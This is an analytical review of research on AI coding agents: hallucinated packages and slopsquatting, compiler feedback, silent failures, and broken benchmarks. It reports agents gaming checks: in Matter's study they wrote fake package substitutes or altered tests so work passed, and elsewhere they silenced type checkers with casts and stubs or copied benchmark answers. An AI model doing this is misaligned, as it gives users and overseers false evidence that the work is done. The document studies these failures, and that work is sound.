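If a model suggests a package that does not exist, the installation fails and the user loses a few minutes. The mistake becomes dangerous when an attacker finds out which names models tend to invent and uploads malicious code under one of them. The next user who follows the model's suggestion installs that code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

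The attack depends on models repeating the same invented names, which they often do. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes an early demonstration by the researcher Bar Lanyado, who noticed that models kept recommending a non-existent package called `huggingface-cli`. Lanyado uploaded a harmless package under that name, and it had about 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems also download packages, so the number of people who installed it was probably lower.

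Churilov checked 2,282 package names that did not exist when models produced them and found that 25 (about 1%) had been registered roughly six months later. One of the 25 had carried malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and companies also register names to keep attackers from using them, so the share registered for attacks may be lower than 1%.

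Churilov's list of package names that all five models invent had been public by accident since April 30, 2026, which allowed a test of whether publication attracts attackers. Someone registered 1 of the 104 names on the final list and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group. The test was too small to settle the question because it could reliably detect only an increase to about 10%.

The risk from a single answer is low. If invented names that someone has since registered come up as often as other invented names, between two and four answers in 10,000 would include one, and some of those packages are harmless. But models write a very large amount of code, and one installation can compromise a company. Old names are also a risk, since the models suggested at least 23 that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

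These package problems are less common in changes to existing projects than in new projects, because changes rarely need new packages. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that 1.3% of the changes agents proposed to public projects added a package.

### Agents that install their own packages

The models Churilov tested answered in a single attempt and could not look anything up. An agent that tries to install an invented package gets an error within seconds and can choose another, so many of these mistakes should never reach the user. Vangala and Malik's study supports this, since nearly every project worked once the agent had seen the errors during repair rounds. Churilov did not test agents and leaves open whether looking packages up would eliminate hallucinations.

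More support comes from a study of outdated package versions. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave 60 tasks to Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and to OpenCode, another coding agent, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Claude Code declared a version that excluded the latest release in 29% of runs, and OpenCode in 39%. In JavaScript and Python neither agent ever did, mostly because they used install commands that look up the latest release and write it into the manifest. For GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software projects, no such command exists. Both agents wrote the version from memory, and it was outdated in all 30 runs each. (An older version is sometimes a deliberate choice, for compatibility.)

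Outdated versions may contain known security vulnerabilities. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) reports that 2.5% of the package versions agents chose in public projects had known vulnerabilities, compared with 1.6% for people.

An agent's own tests can still miss an undeclared package. Python's basic install command, `pip install`, does not add the package to the manifest. If an agent installs `rich` this way and does not list it, the program passes every test on that machine but fails on a machine without `rich`. The agent would have to repeat its tests in a clean environment to notice.

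If an attacker has registered a wrong package name that a model uses, the installation succeeds, and malicious code may run during it, before any test starts. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) reports that agents reliably catch obvious misspellings but sometimes install plausible wrong names, and that none of the four tools tested checks packages automatically before installing them.

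Sharma and colleagues built such a check, which looks up every package before the agent can write it into a manifest and blocks outdated versions and nonexistent names. With the check in place, Claude Code ended up using the latest release in 39 of the 42 runs where it had first tried an outdated one. But a malicious package already in the registry would pass, because the check only verifies that the name exists and the version is current.

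In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) also tried to catch these packages, using a classifier that relies mainly on how many maintainers a package has and whether it links to a code repository. They tested small open models on 300 prompts, about a third of which were meant to make the models invent packages. Half of the 179 names that their system flagged were already on PyPI, so checking only whether a package exists would have missed them. That share is probably too high, because at least 54 of those flags were for names such as `pil`, `faiss` and `skimage`, which are the correct import names of well-known packages. The system may have made the same mistake that Churilov corrected.

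Some agents also respond to a missing package by faking it. Matter built small projects that needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to get, for example because it was on a company's private server. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a substitute or changed the tests. SetupX, a system that prepares projects to run, did this in all 16 runs with the model Qwen3.5 Plus. When Matter changed the prompt to forbid substitutes and tell the agent to report the problem, it still happened in 15 of 24 runs. A user would see the tests pass even though the program lacked the real package's functions.

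The design of the agent made a large difference. Matter wrote a simpler agent with a direct rule against substitutes and a clear way to stop and report the problem. Neither Qwen3.5 Plus nor GPT-5.6 Luna faked the package in any of the 16 runs with this agent.

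## What changes when the model sees the compiler's errors

Nearly every project in Vangala and Malik's study ran once the agents had seen the error messages from the test machine. Compiler feedback applies the same idea to compilation errors by returning the compiler's messages to the model so that it can revise its code. In a 2026 experiment with seven models, this cut the average compiler error rate from 65.9% to 20.7% and more than doubled the number of correct programs. But the programs that compiled after feedback were generally no more likely to be correct than those that compiled without it.

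### The feedback loop

In the feedback loop, software compiles the model's program and stops if the compiler accepts it. Otherwise it prompts the model with the program and the error messages for a corrected version, and repeats the process up to a set number of rounds. Unlike constrained decoding, the loop also works with closed models.

Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, measured the effect of compiler feedback on 16 models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. The models wrote C programs for 699 tasks from Rosetta Code, a website that collects solutions to the same tasks in many programming languages. Each model attempted every task once without help and once in a loop with the compiler gcc, for up to five rounds. The share of programs that compiled rose for every model, by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B went from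 92.0% to 99.9%, leaving one failed task. Most of the gain came early, and by the third round all but the two smallest models had produced at least 92% of the programs they eventually got to compile.

Qwen 3 4B made the largest gain, from 18.0% to 97.4%, but probably not by repairing its code. An average of 338 lines changed between its first and second attempts, far more than it takes to fix a few errors. Much of the gain may come from better formatting. The study counted an answer as a failure if it contained no code or if the software could not separate the code from the explanation around it, and only the prompts from the second round on asked for a marked code block.

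Feedback worked best when the error message pointed to a specific repair. On the tasks that improved most, it removed 87% of undefined references (calls to missing functions, or programs without a main function) and 75% of syntax errors. When a model had written in the wrong language, usually Python, feedback removed only 44% of the failures. A C compiler given Python code reports syntax errors but doesn't identify the code as Python.

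Kjellberg and colleagues also checked by hand whether the programs for three of the tasks worked. Of the 48 programs in each set-up, the number that were correct rose from 12 to 16, and the number that were partly correct rose from 10 to 18. The sample is small, but most of the improvement was in partly correct programs.

The content of the message matters too, at least for weaker models. In *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026) planted one type error in each of 60 programs and varied the feedback the agent received. The programs were written in Shplait, a teaching language that models have hardly seen in training. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B repaired 33.5% of them when it saw only failed tests. It repaired 41.7% when it saw the two conflicting types, usually without a location, and 47.8% when the message also gave the place where the checker had detected the conflict.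 In 21 of the 60 programs, that place was on a different line from the planted error. When the message listed all the expressions involved, the model repaired 52.8%.

Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired between 92.8% and 95.7% of the programs under all four conditions, so longer messages could raise its rate only slightly. Replacing every name in the programs with a meaningless one lowered the rate to 62.8% with failed tests, 54.0% with the shortest type errors and 69.7% with the longest. A bare statement that two types conflict can therefore be less useful than a list of failed tests. Longer messages did not increase the number of tokens the model read per attempt, which with the original names was about 8,700 for the longest messages, 8,800 for the shortest and 14,700 for test results alone.

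### Checking a half-written program

One mistake can produce many error messages. If a model gives a field the wrong name when it defines a data structure, every later line that uses the right name fails. The code that follows may add its own errors. In tests by Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, the error reports on finished Rust programs averaged 13.8 messages, and some contained several hundred. The model then has to identify the message that describes the original fault.

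Generative compilation, which Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues introduced in July 2026, runs the compiler while the model is still writing. Because an ordinary compiler rejects unfinished programs, a tool called a sealor makes a temporary copy of the program, closes whatever is still open and fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type. The Rust compiler then checks the copy under its unmodified rules.

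Their example is the function mentioned earlier, which uses a reference to the start of a message after deleting that part:

```rust
fn fmt_msg(msg: &mut String) -> String {
    let tag = &msg[..HEADER_SIZE];      // tag refers to the header
    msg.drain(..HEADER_SIZE);           // deletes the header from msg
    let prio = tag.starts_with("HIGH"); // looks at the header again
    // three more lines build the result
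}
```

In Rust, taking a reference to a value is called borrowing it. A program may have several references that only read a value, or one that can change it, but not both at the same time. Here `tag` still needs the message on the fourth line, so the third line may not change it. With ordinary feedback, the model finds this out after it has written the whole function. Generative compilation finds the fault earlier:

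1. The model writes as far as `let prio = tag`. The program could still be valid, because `tag` might be the beginning of a longer name, such as that of a function defined further down.
2. The model adds the dot. This commits it to the existing variable `tag`, and no continuation can now make the program valid.
3. The sealor copies the finished lines unchanged. It drops the unfinished `let prio =` and keeps only the use of the variable, as `&tag;`.
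4. It adds `hole_val()`, a placeholder for the text that the function must return, and closes the bracket.
5. The compiler rejects the copy because of the conflict between `tag` and `drain`. The software translates the line numbers in the message back to the model's own program.
6. The software stops the model and restarts it with the partial program and the message in the prompt. The model now writes `msg[..HEADER_SIZE].to_string()` on the second line, which makes `tag` a separate copy of the header, and the function compiles.

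The sealor must not make the compiler reject a partial program that the model could still finish correctly, because the model would then discard good code. Missing an error does less harm, because a later check can still find it. The software therefore ignores errors that later code might resolve, such as a call to a function that has not been defined yet. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove, for a small formal model of Rust, that their method never rejects a program that could still be completed. For the full language, they give only informal arguments.

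In a test of how early the method notices errors, 961 faulty files were replayed at the speed at which a model would write them. In the median case, the method reported the error 3 lines after the place that the compiler marks in the finished file, compared with 89 lines when waiting for the end of the file. Its reports were also shorter, averaging 5.5 messages.

### The experiment on Rust

Seven models from 2026 attempted two kinds of tasks twice each in three set-ups: without feedback, with feedback after generation, and with feedback both during and after generation. In the third set-up, the compiler could interrupt a model up to ten times. The model then finished its program and used any remaining rounds for feedback after generation, so both set-ups with feedback had the same total limit of 15 or 20 rounds, depending on the task.

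Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues chose both kinds of tasks because they often produce Rust compiler errors. For the first, the models translated C projects into Rust, one file at a time. The researchers started with the 100 projects in an existing benchmark, found that GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 could solve about 80 without feedback, and kept the other 20. The error rates below therefore apply to translations that are harder than usual.

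The second kind tests code against changed library interfaces. The researchers took the 100 most downloaded Rust packages that had a new version in the previous six months and selected those whose public functions or types had changed. They built 30 small programs that need the new version, although the models had learned the old one. Apart from type mismatches, the error that most often interrupted the models was a call with the wrong number of arguments (18% of reports). This error is expected when a function has gained or lost a parameter.

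| | No feedback | Feedback after generation | Feedback during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, translation: did not compile | 51.8% | 7.5% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, translation: correct | 32.0% | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, changed libraries: did not compile | 51.7% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, changed libraries: correct | 43.3% | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, translation: did not compile | 46.1% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
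| GPT-5.3-Codex, translation: correct | 35.5% | 61.0% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, changed libraries: did not compile | 65.0% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, changed libraries: correct | 35.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Averaged over all seven models and both tasks, the compiler error rate without feedback was 65.9%, and 26% of programs were correct. Feedback after generation lowered the error rate to 20.7% and raised the share of correct programs to 60%. Feedback during generation improved these figures a little further, to 13.1% and 63%.

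The extra benefit of early feedback varied a lot between models. On the library tasks, it raised the share of correct programs from 53.3% to 71.7% for GLM 5.2, an open model, but lowered it from 48.3% to 41.7% for the small Qwen3.5 9B. Weaker models often repeated the same faulty beginning after an interruption, which the researchers attribute partly to the unfamiliar form of the feedback.

The ordinary feedback loop added an average of 233 seconds per task, which made generation almost four times as long. Early feedback added 135 seconds, because the models did not have to finish files that could no longer compile. The saving came mostly from the models that needed many rounds. Qwen3.5 9B went from 879 to 357 seconds per translation, while the time for Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. Raising the limit from 15 to 20 rounds would have increased the share of compiling programs by only 2.1 percentage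 points at most.

Pyrefly's *Talk* (2026), by the developers of a Python type checker, also supports early feedback. They gave agents a type checker to use while working on existing software projects. Checking after every edit worked best. When the check ran only at the end, the agents never went back to fix anything. The success rate rose from about 80% to 84% in code with many type hints, but it did not improve in code with few, because the agents were distracted by type errors in neighbouring code and fixed those instead of doing the task. The two groups of projects were also tested with different models and type checkers, so type hints may not explain the whole difference.

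None of these experiments includes a model released after July 2026. Two models already solved 80 translation projects without help from the compiler, which suggests that newer models may need less of it.

### How many compiling programs are correct

The share of compiling programs that were correct can be calculated from the table above, though Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues do not report it. Without feedback, 48.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's translations compiled and 32.0% were correct, so the share was 66%. With feedback after generation, 92.5% compiled and 61.0% were correct, which is again 66%. With early feedback, 97.4% compiled and 62.3% were correct, which is 64%.

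The next table gives this share for all seven models. The three figures in each cell are for no feedback, feedback after generation and feedback during generation.

| Model | Translation | Changed libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66%, 66%, 64% | 90%, 91%, 87% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 66%, 63%, 63% | 100%, 87%, 83% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 61%, 59%, 58% | 84%, 94%, 92% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 69%, 65%, 61% | 88%, 88%, 86% |
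| GLM 5.2 | 64%, 62%, 60% | 100%, 97%, 86% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 65%, 63%, 61% | 100%, 87%, 84% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 57%, 47%, 51% | 100%, 85%, 74% |

On translation, the share of compiled programs that were correct was slightly lower with feedback for every model, though Claude Opus 4.8 dropped only half a percentage point after ordinary feedback. On the library tasks, the share clearly rose only for Gemini 3.5 Flash and stayed level or fell for the other models. Some of the library figures are based on very few programs. Each model produced 60 outputs per set-up, but only six of Qwen3.5 9B's compiled without feedback, and its 100% reflects that all six were correct.

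The share of compiling programs that are correct can fall even if feedback makes no program worse, because the programs that compile at the first attempt are probably easier and feedback adds harder ones to the group. For Claude Opus 4.8 on translation, ordinary feedback raised the share of outputs that compiled by 44.3 points and the share that were correct by 29.0. About two thirds of the additional compiling programs were correct, the same proportion as before feedback. Early feedback then added another 4.9 points of compiling programs but only 1.3 points of correct ones.

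The compiler's messages cover names, types and references but not what the C original did, so a model can fix the errors without getting closer to the right behaviour. On the library tasks, the compiling programs were correct more often, perhaps because the main difficulty was the changed interface, which the compiler can check. Those tasks also averaged only 3.2 tests each, so some faulty programs may have passed.

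Krishnamurthi and Flatt obtained a very different figure. Of 872 repaired programs that passed the type checker, 854 (97.9%) also passed all their tests. As they point out, each program had been correct until they planted a single error in it, so undoing that error made it correct again. A newly written program can have other faults. The 97.9% is probably too high even for repairs, because the count seems to leave out runs that stopped at the agent's retry limit. The 872 programs are exactly the 854 successes plus 18 runs that timed out with failing tests. Runs that hit the retry limit made up 43% of all runs with type checking, and some of them may also have passed the type checker and failed the tests.

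### Repairs by older models

Nogueira and colleagues gave their older models up to two rounds of feedback on contest programs and recorded what happened to each kind of error. The second column of the table shows the number of programs that no longer had the error but still failed some tests.

| Compilation error | Error remained | Error gone, tests failed | All tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 19.6% | 68.0% | 12.4% |
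| Type mismatch | 33.7% | 58.5% | 7.8% |
| Ownership or lifetime (Rust) | 33.6% | 53.5% | 12.9% |
| Undeclared variable | 23.6% | 71.0% | 5.3% |
| Undeclared function | 13.7% | 78.4% | 7.9% |

After feedback, one missing import in five remained, although adding an import usually takes one line. The researchers' conclusion that feedback resolves missing imports "reliably" is therefore too strong. They reason that these errors need only a local change, while errors that involve several parts of a program persist. Type mismatches did persist more often than missing imports. But models removed calls to undeclared functions more often than they fixed missing imports, even though the researchers count those calls among the errors that require more reasoning.

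Their explanation works even less well when success means a fully correct program. Rust's ownership errors are among the hardest to repair, but programs with those errors ended up correct slightly more often than programs with missing imports. Whether a repaired program passes its tests probably depends less on the error than on whether the model had already found a correct solution to the problem.

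Runtime errors were harder to repair than compilation errors. Depending on the kind of error, between 62.5% and 75.3% of the programs still crashed or no longer compiled after feedback, and only 3.6% to 9.9% passed all tests. Part of the difference comes from how unrepaired programs were counted. A program with a runtime error counted as unrepaired if it crashed for any reason, but one with a compilation error counted only if the original error remained. A crash message is also less informative, because it gives the line where the program stopped, and the value that caused the crash may have come from somewhere else.

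### Silencing the compiler

A model can also remove an error message without fixing the fault. It can add a cast, which in some languages only makes the compiler treat a value as a different type. It can turn off a check, or replace the difficult part with a stub, a function with the right name and types that does no real work.

A stub can easily get past a compiler, as the placeholder in generative compilation shows. The Rust compiler accepts `hole_val()` as a value of whatever type the program needs, but the program crashes if it runs that call. Rust's standard marker for unwritten functions, `unimplemented!()`, has much the same effect. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues gave their models files containing these markers and instructed them to replace every one. They also prohibited `unsafe` blocks, in which Rust permits operations whose memory safety the compiler can't check. A compile rate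 alone would not show whether a model had replaced all the markers.

Krishnamurthi and Flatt discovered the problem by accident. An early version of their experiment gave results that looked absurd, so they compared the programs before and after repair. Many edits were meaningless because the agents had only satisfied the type checker in code that no test ran. Where the checker expects a number, for example, an arbitrary number satisfies it. The researchers then extended their tests until every planted error caused at least five failures.

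Real projects also provide some evidence. In TypeScript, the type `any` turns off most type checking for a value. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 changes proposed by agents with 269 proposed by people, all involving types. Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per change, compared with 0.24 for people. Agents also made more use of type assertions, TypeScript's form of cast, and of the `!` operator, which tells the compiler to assume a value is not missing.

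Lee and colleagues suggest that agents put successful compilation ahead of sound types. Their figures fit this but don't establish it. They counted additions of `any` per change, not per line, so larger changes could also explain the agents' higher total. GitHub Copilot removed `any` more often than it added it, unlike the other four agents. The study also did not check whether agents added `any` in response to error messages, so it can't show that they did it to silence the compiler.

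## Code that compiles and runs but is wrong

A compiler can't check whether code does what the programmer wanted, so finding a silent failure takes tests or a careful reader. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, had four models each try to fix the same 50 bugs five times. GPT-5 submitted a change on all 250 of its runs, so anyone who checked only whether the agent had finished would have counted every run as a success. Only 111 of the changes (44%) passed the tests, and on 19 of the bugs all five changes failed.

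### How SWE-bench Verified works

Mehta's bugs come from SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies widely used from 2024 onwards to measure their models' progress in programming. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the original SWE-bench, from 2023, as a set of problems that people had reported in 12 open-source Python projects and the projects' programmers had since fixed. An agent gets the problem report and the project's files from before the fix, and has to write its own fix.

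The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass after the fix, so it checks for damage to other behavior. A change resolves the task only if it passes both sets.

Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, because the description left out a requirement or the tests accepted only one solution. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three engineers to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

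### Five runs at the same bug

Mehta took ten tasks from each of five projects, including the web framework Django and the astronomy library astropy. All four models ran in the same simple agent program, at temperature 0.5 with a limit of 250 steps. The submit rate is the share of runs that ended with a change, whether or not it resolved the task.

| Model | Submit rate | Resolve rate | Tasks with five submissions, all wrong | Share of failed runs on those tasks |
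|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

Gemini submitted least often but resolved more tasks than GPT-5. In all five runs of one task, it repeated the same few file-reading commands until it ran out of steps, and never edited anything. Those runs wasted money, but they were easy to recognize as failures because they changed no code.

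Mehta calls it a "silent semantic failure" when a model submits a change on all five runs and none of them is right. By that definition, 68% of GPT-5's failures were silent. For a user who can't test the code, this figure is too low, because GPT-5 submitted something every time and so all 139 of its failed runs looked finished. The narrower definition is still useful, because it picks out the tasks on which another attempt would not have helped. (It uses only submissions and test results, so it also includes any change that made the program crash.)

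A model that misreads a request the same way every time is consistent but always wrong. Mehta's claim that almost every task had either five successful runs or none is too strong for GPT-5, which had mixed results on at least 11 of the 50 tasks. GPT-5 had 44 failed runs outside the 19 tasks it never solved, and each task it solved at least once can account for at most four of them.

Other kinds of consistency don't predict correctness any better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most successful of the four models, took a similar number of steps in each run, but its changes varied the most from run to run, while Gemini's varied the least.

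### Why the wrong changes resemble one another

Mehta also compared the wrong changes a model wrote for the same task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the text of GPT-5's wrong changes overlapped by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.01 for changes from different tasks. Mehta concludes that the model repeats the same misreading rather than simply making random errors.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because any two changes for the same task are likely to edit the same part of the same project, whether or not they are correct. Across all 50 tasks, including those it solved, GPT-5's changes had an average similarity of 0.29, so its wrong changes seem to have been no more alike than usual. The same is true of Gemini and Llama. Only Claude's wrong changes were more alike than its changes overall (0.18 against 0.13).

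Individual cases are better evidence that a model repeatedly misreads a task. In one astropy task, the library was converting a certain kind of table data to a special type, and the fix was to delete the few lines that did this. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning that the behaviour would change in future, taking 30 to 50 steps each time. GPT-5 made the same mistake in seven steps. The mistake is understandable, since programmers often warn users before removing a feature.

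Models from different companies also tended to fail on the same tasks. At least three of the four models failed silently on seven tasks, and all four failed on eight tasks in every run. Mehta suspects that the obvious reading of these reports leads to the wrong fix.

Mehta found that resolve rates hardly changed when models had to state their understanding of the bug before editing anything, a step that might help if misreadings are the cause. Claude's rate went from 65.2% to 64.8%, and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. When GPT-5 had to write a failing test first, its rate was 44.0%, although the number of tasks with five wrong submissions fell from 19 to 16. If a model bases a test on its own misreading, the test will pass as soon as the model has implemented that misreading.

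### A bug that somebody had already fixed

For ten of the tasks, Mehta applied the correct fix before the agent started but still gave it the original bug report. The agent should have tried to reproduce the bug, found that it was gone and submitted nothing. Each model had 50 runs and edited the code anyway in 60% to 90% of them. GPT-5 stopped without making a change in 40% of its runs, but the other models rarely did.

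There were only ten tasks, and the count includes every edit, so some of the changes may have been harmless. But old bug reports often stay open after someone has fixed the bug, so an agent working through a list of them unattended will regularly come across reports that need no change.

### Repeated trials on other kinds of work

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on work other than fixing bugs. The benchmark, which the data company Scale AI published in May 2026, has 284 tasks from 18 open-source projects. In 124 of them, the agent has to answer a question about how a program behaves, usually by running it. In another 90 it has to write tests, and in the other 70 it has to refactor code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. Each agent attempted every task three times.

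| Agent | At least one of three | Average | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 51–72% | 43.5% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 48–67% | 41.9% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex in Codex | 44–64% | 37.4% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 41–59% | 34.9% | 22.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 40–66% | 31.6% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 31–48% | 25.2% | 13.9% |

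The ranges in the second column follow from the other two columns. GPT-5.4 would have at least one success on 51% of tasks if it solved every mixed task twice, and on 72% if it solved every mixed task once.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much less consistent than Claude Opus 4.6. Their averages differed by only three points, but Opus succeeded in all three trials on 22.9% of the tasks and Sonnet on 14.4%.

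Not all of these failures are silent. A language model also checks each result against experts' list of requirements, and a refactoring can fail because the agent left unused code behind. On the tests alone, every model would have passed 60% to 80% of the refactoring tasks. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to write a function that runs a piece of code once and returns the stored result on later calls. It left the old functions in place, and its new one reran the code on every call. A test caught this in all three trials.

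Calamo and colleagues report a far lower figure for repeated success, although all the web applications their agents wrote compiled. They estimate a 0.74% chance that five attempts at the same project with their second set-up would all pass the project's tests. Like their pass@3, this figure comes from a single attempt at each of eight projects. Three of the eight applications passed all their tests, and 3/8 to the fifth power is 0.74%. The third set-up has the same figure because three of its applications also passed all their tests, even though it passed 96% of the individual tests and the second set-up passed only 66%.

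The calculation treats all eight projects as equally difficult. The data would look the same if the agents could always build three of them and never the other five, but the chance of five successes in a row would then average 37.5%. Two of the three successful projects were the same in both set-ups, which suggests that some projects were easier and that 0.74% is too low.

In *SWE-NFI*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve the documentation, error handling or structure of Python code without changing its behaviour, and ran each of 188 tasks five times. Codex, using GPT-5.3-Codex, returned valid Python in 99.3% of its runs, but only 64.8% of the valid results passed the checks for preserved behaviour. For Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 93.7% and 70.0%.

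Some of these failures probably come from the agent software rather than the model. With GPT-4.1, 66.3% of valid results passed the checks in one agent program, but 4.8% passed in another.

### Tests that accept wrong code

The accuracy of these figures depends on how thorough the tests are. Researchers noticed early on that incorrect programs could pass weak tests, so the EvalPlus project created HumanEval+ in 2023.

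Agents also write weak tests. SWE Atlas checks an agent's tests by replacing the code they are supposed to cover with a version that does nothing, then running them again. Good tests should then fail. In one task, the code was a function that processes incoming mail, and the replacement returned 0. GPT-5.4 had written a test with messages that the program had already seen. A working function also returns 0 for such messages and leaves the mailbox unchanged, so the test passed with both versions. The reference solution used messages that the function should mark as read, delete or move, and the empty function did none of these.

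Raghavendra and colleagues found that, in the tests that failed the check, the agents mostly tested what a function should do and rarely what it should leave unchanged. An agent that relies on such tests to check its own code can easily mistake a silent failure for success.

### Tests that reject correct code

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It had audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of those tasks.

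In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. The tests for one task in pylint, a Python code checker, import a function called `get_annotation`. That name is not in the task description, so a correct fix that uses a different one fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One fix in the mathematics library sympy addressed three problems, but the task described only one of them, and models that solved it failed the tests for the other two.

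The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every fair task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%. The research group Epoch AI gives a lower estimate of 5% to 10%, partly because the projects had accepted every fix the benchmark is based on. But the tests written for a good fix may still reject a different good fix.

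Faulty tests probably rejected some correct changes that Mehta counts as silent failures. If 16% of tasks are faulty, a typical sample of 50 would include about eight. Mehta also found eight tasks that no model solved, though these may not be the faulty ones.

OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review by AI agents and a researcher had found that 200 of the 731 public tasks (27%) were broken, and a separate review by software engineers had found 249 (34%). Some tests were too strict and others too weak. The engineers identified weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

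The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. One review found that 66% of the benchmark's tasks were sound, and another found 73%. The best model must therefore have passed some broken tasks, equal to at least 14% of the benchmark by the first review's count or 8% by the second's. Weak tests account for some of these passes.

### Remembered and copied solutions

A model can also pass because the answer was in its training data. The projects in SWE-bench Verified and their fixes are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, with up to 15 turns to get them to output what they had memorized. Each model could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task, in some cases. For the astropy task above, Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced the lines that the fix had deleted, including the comment above them.

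Memorized information like this can help a model pass an unfair test. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The model also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

Agents with access to a project's history or to the internet can copy the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. In several runs in METR's *Research Update* (2025), the agent found the original programmer's fix on GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, and METR excluded those runs. SWE Atlas deletes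 each project's history before the agent starts. It reports a check of 210 trials by two OpenAI models, which found that the agent had looked for the project's files online in four trials and still failed all four.

Remembering or copying published answers raises a model's benchmark scores without making it more useful on a private project, which has no published answer. Faking is a greater danger to users because it can happen in any project. For example, the agents in Matter's study wrote a substitute for a missing package so that the tests would pass.

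### Maintainers' judgement of changes that pass

A project may still reject a change that passes the tests without cheating. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, judged 296 changes by five models. The newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes were for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, and 265 of the changes had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

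For comparison, the maintainers also judged 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. They would have accepted only 68% of these, so their standards are either stricter now or somewhat unpredictable. METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns 34% into 50%. On average, the acceptance rate was 35 points lower than the test pass rate before the adjustment and 24 points lower after it.

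Many of the rejected changes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others failed silently, either passing the tests without fixing the problem or fixing it but breaking something else. The models had only one attempt, while people normally revise a change after a maintainer comments on it. METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the faults.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. The tests had rejected a change that was good enough to accept on only one task. This rate of unfair tests is much lower than in OpenAI's audit, which covered only tasks that a strong model kept failing.

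In a smaller study from 2025, METR estimated how much work remains after code passes its tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and 38% of its runs passed the tests. METR's staff, who were not maintainers of those projects, reviewed 15 of the changes, including four that had passed, and considered none ready to use. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, but only one had a fault in its main function. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a change that had passed, compared with the 1.3 hours the original programmers took per task.

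### Whether silent failures are replacing crashes

Silent failures can become a larger share of all failures even as their number falls, as with the kinds of compilation error. This matters when assessing the claim that newer models produce silent failures where older models produced crashes. Suppose an older model has 30 crashes and 20 silent failures in 100 tasks, and a newer one has 2 crashes and 10 silent failures. The silent share of failures has risen from 40% to 83%, but the number of silent failures has halved. The user of the newer model is better off, because 10% of the programs that run without crashing are wrong, down from 29%.

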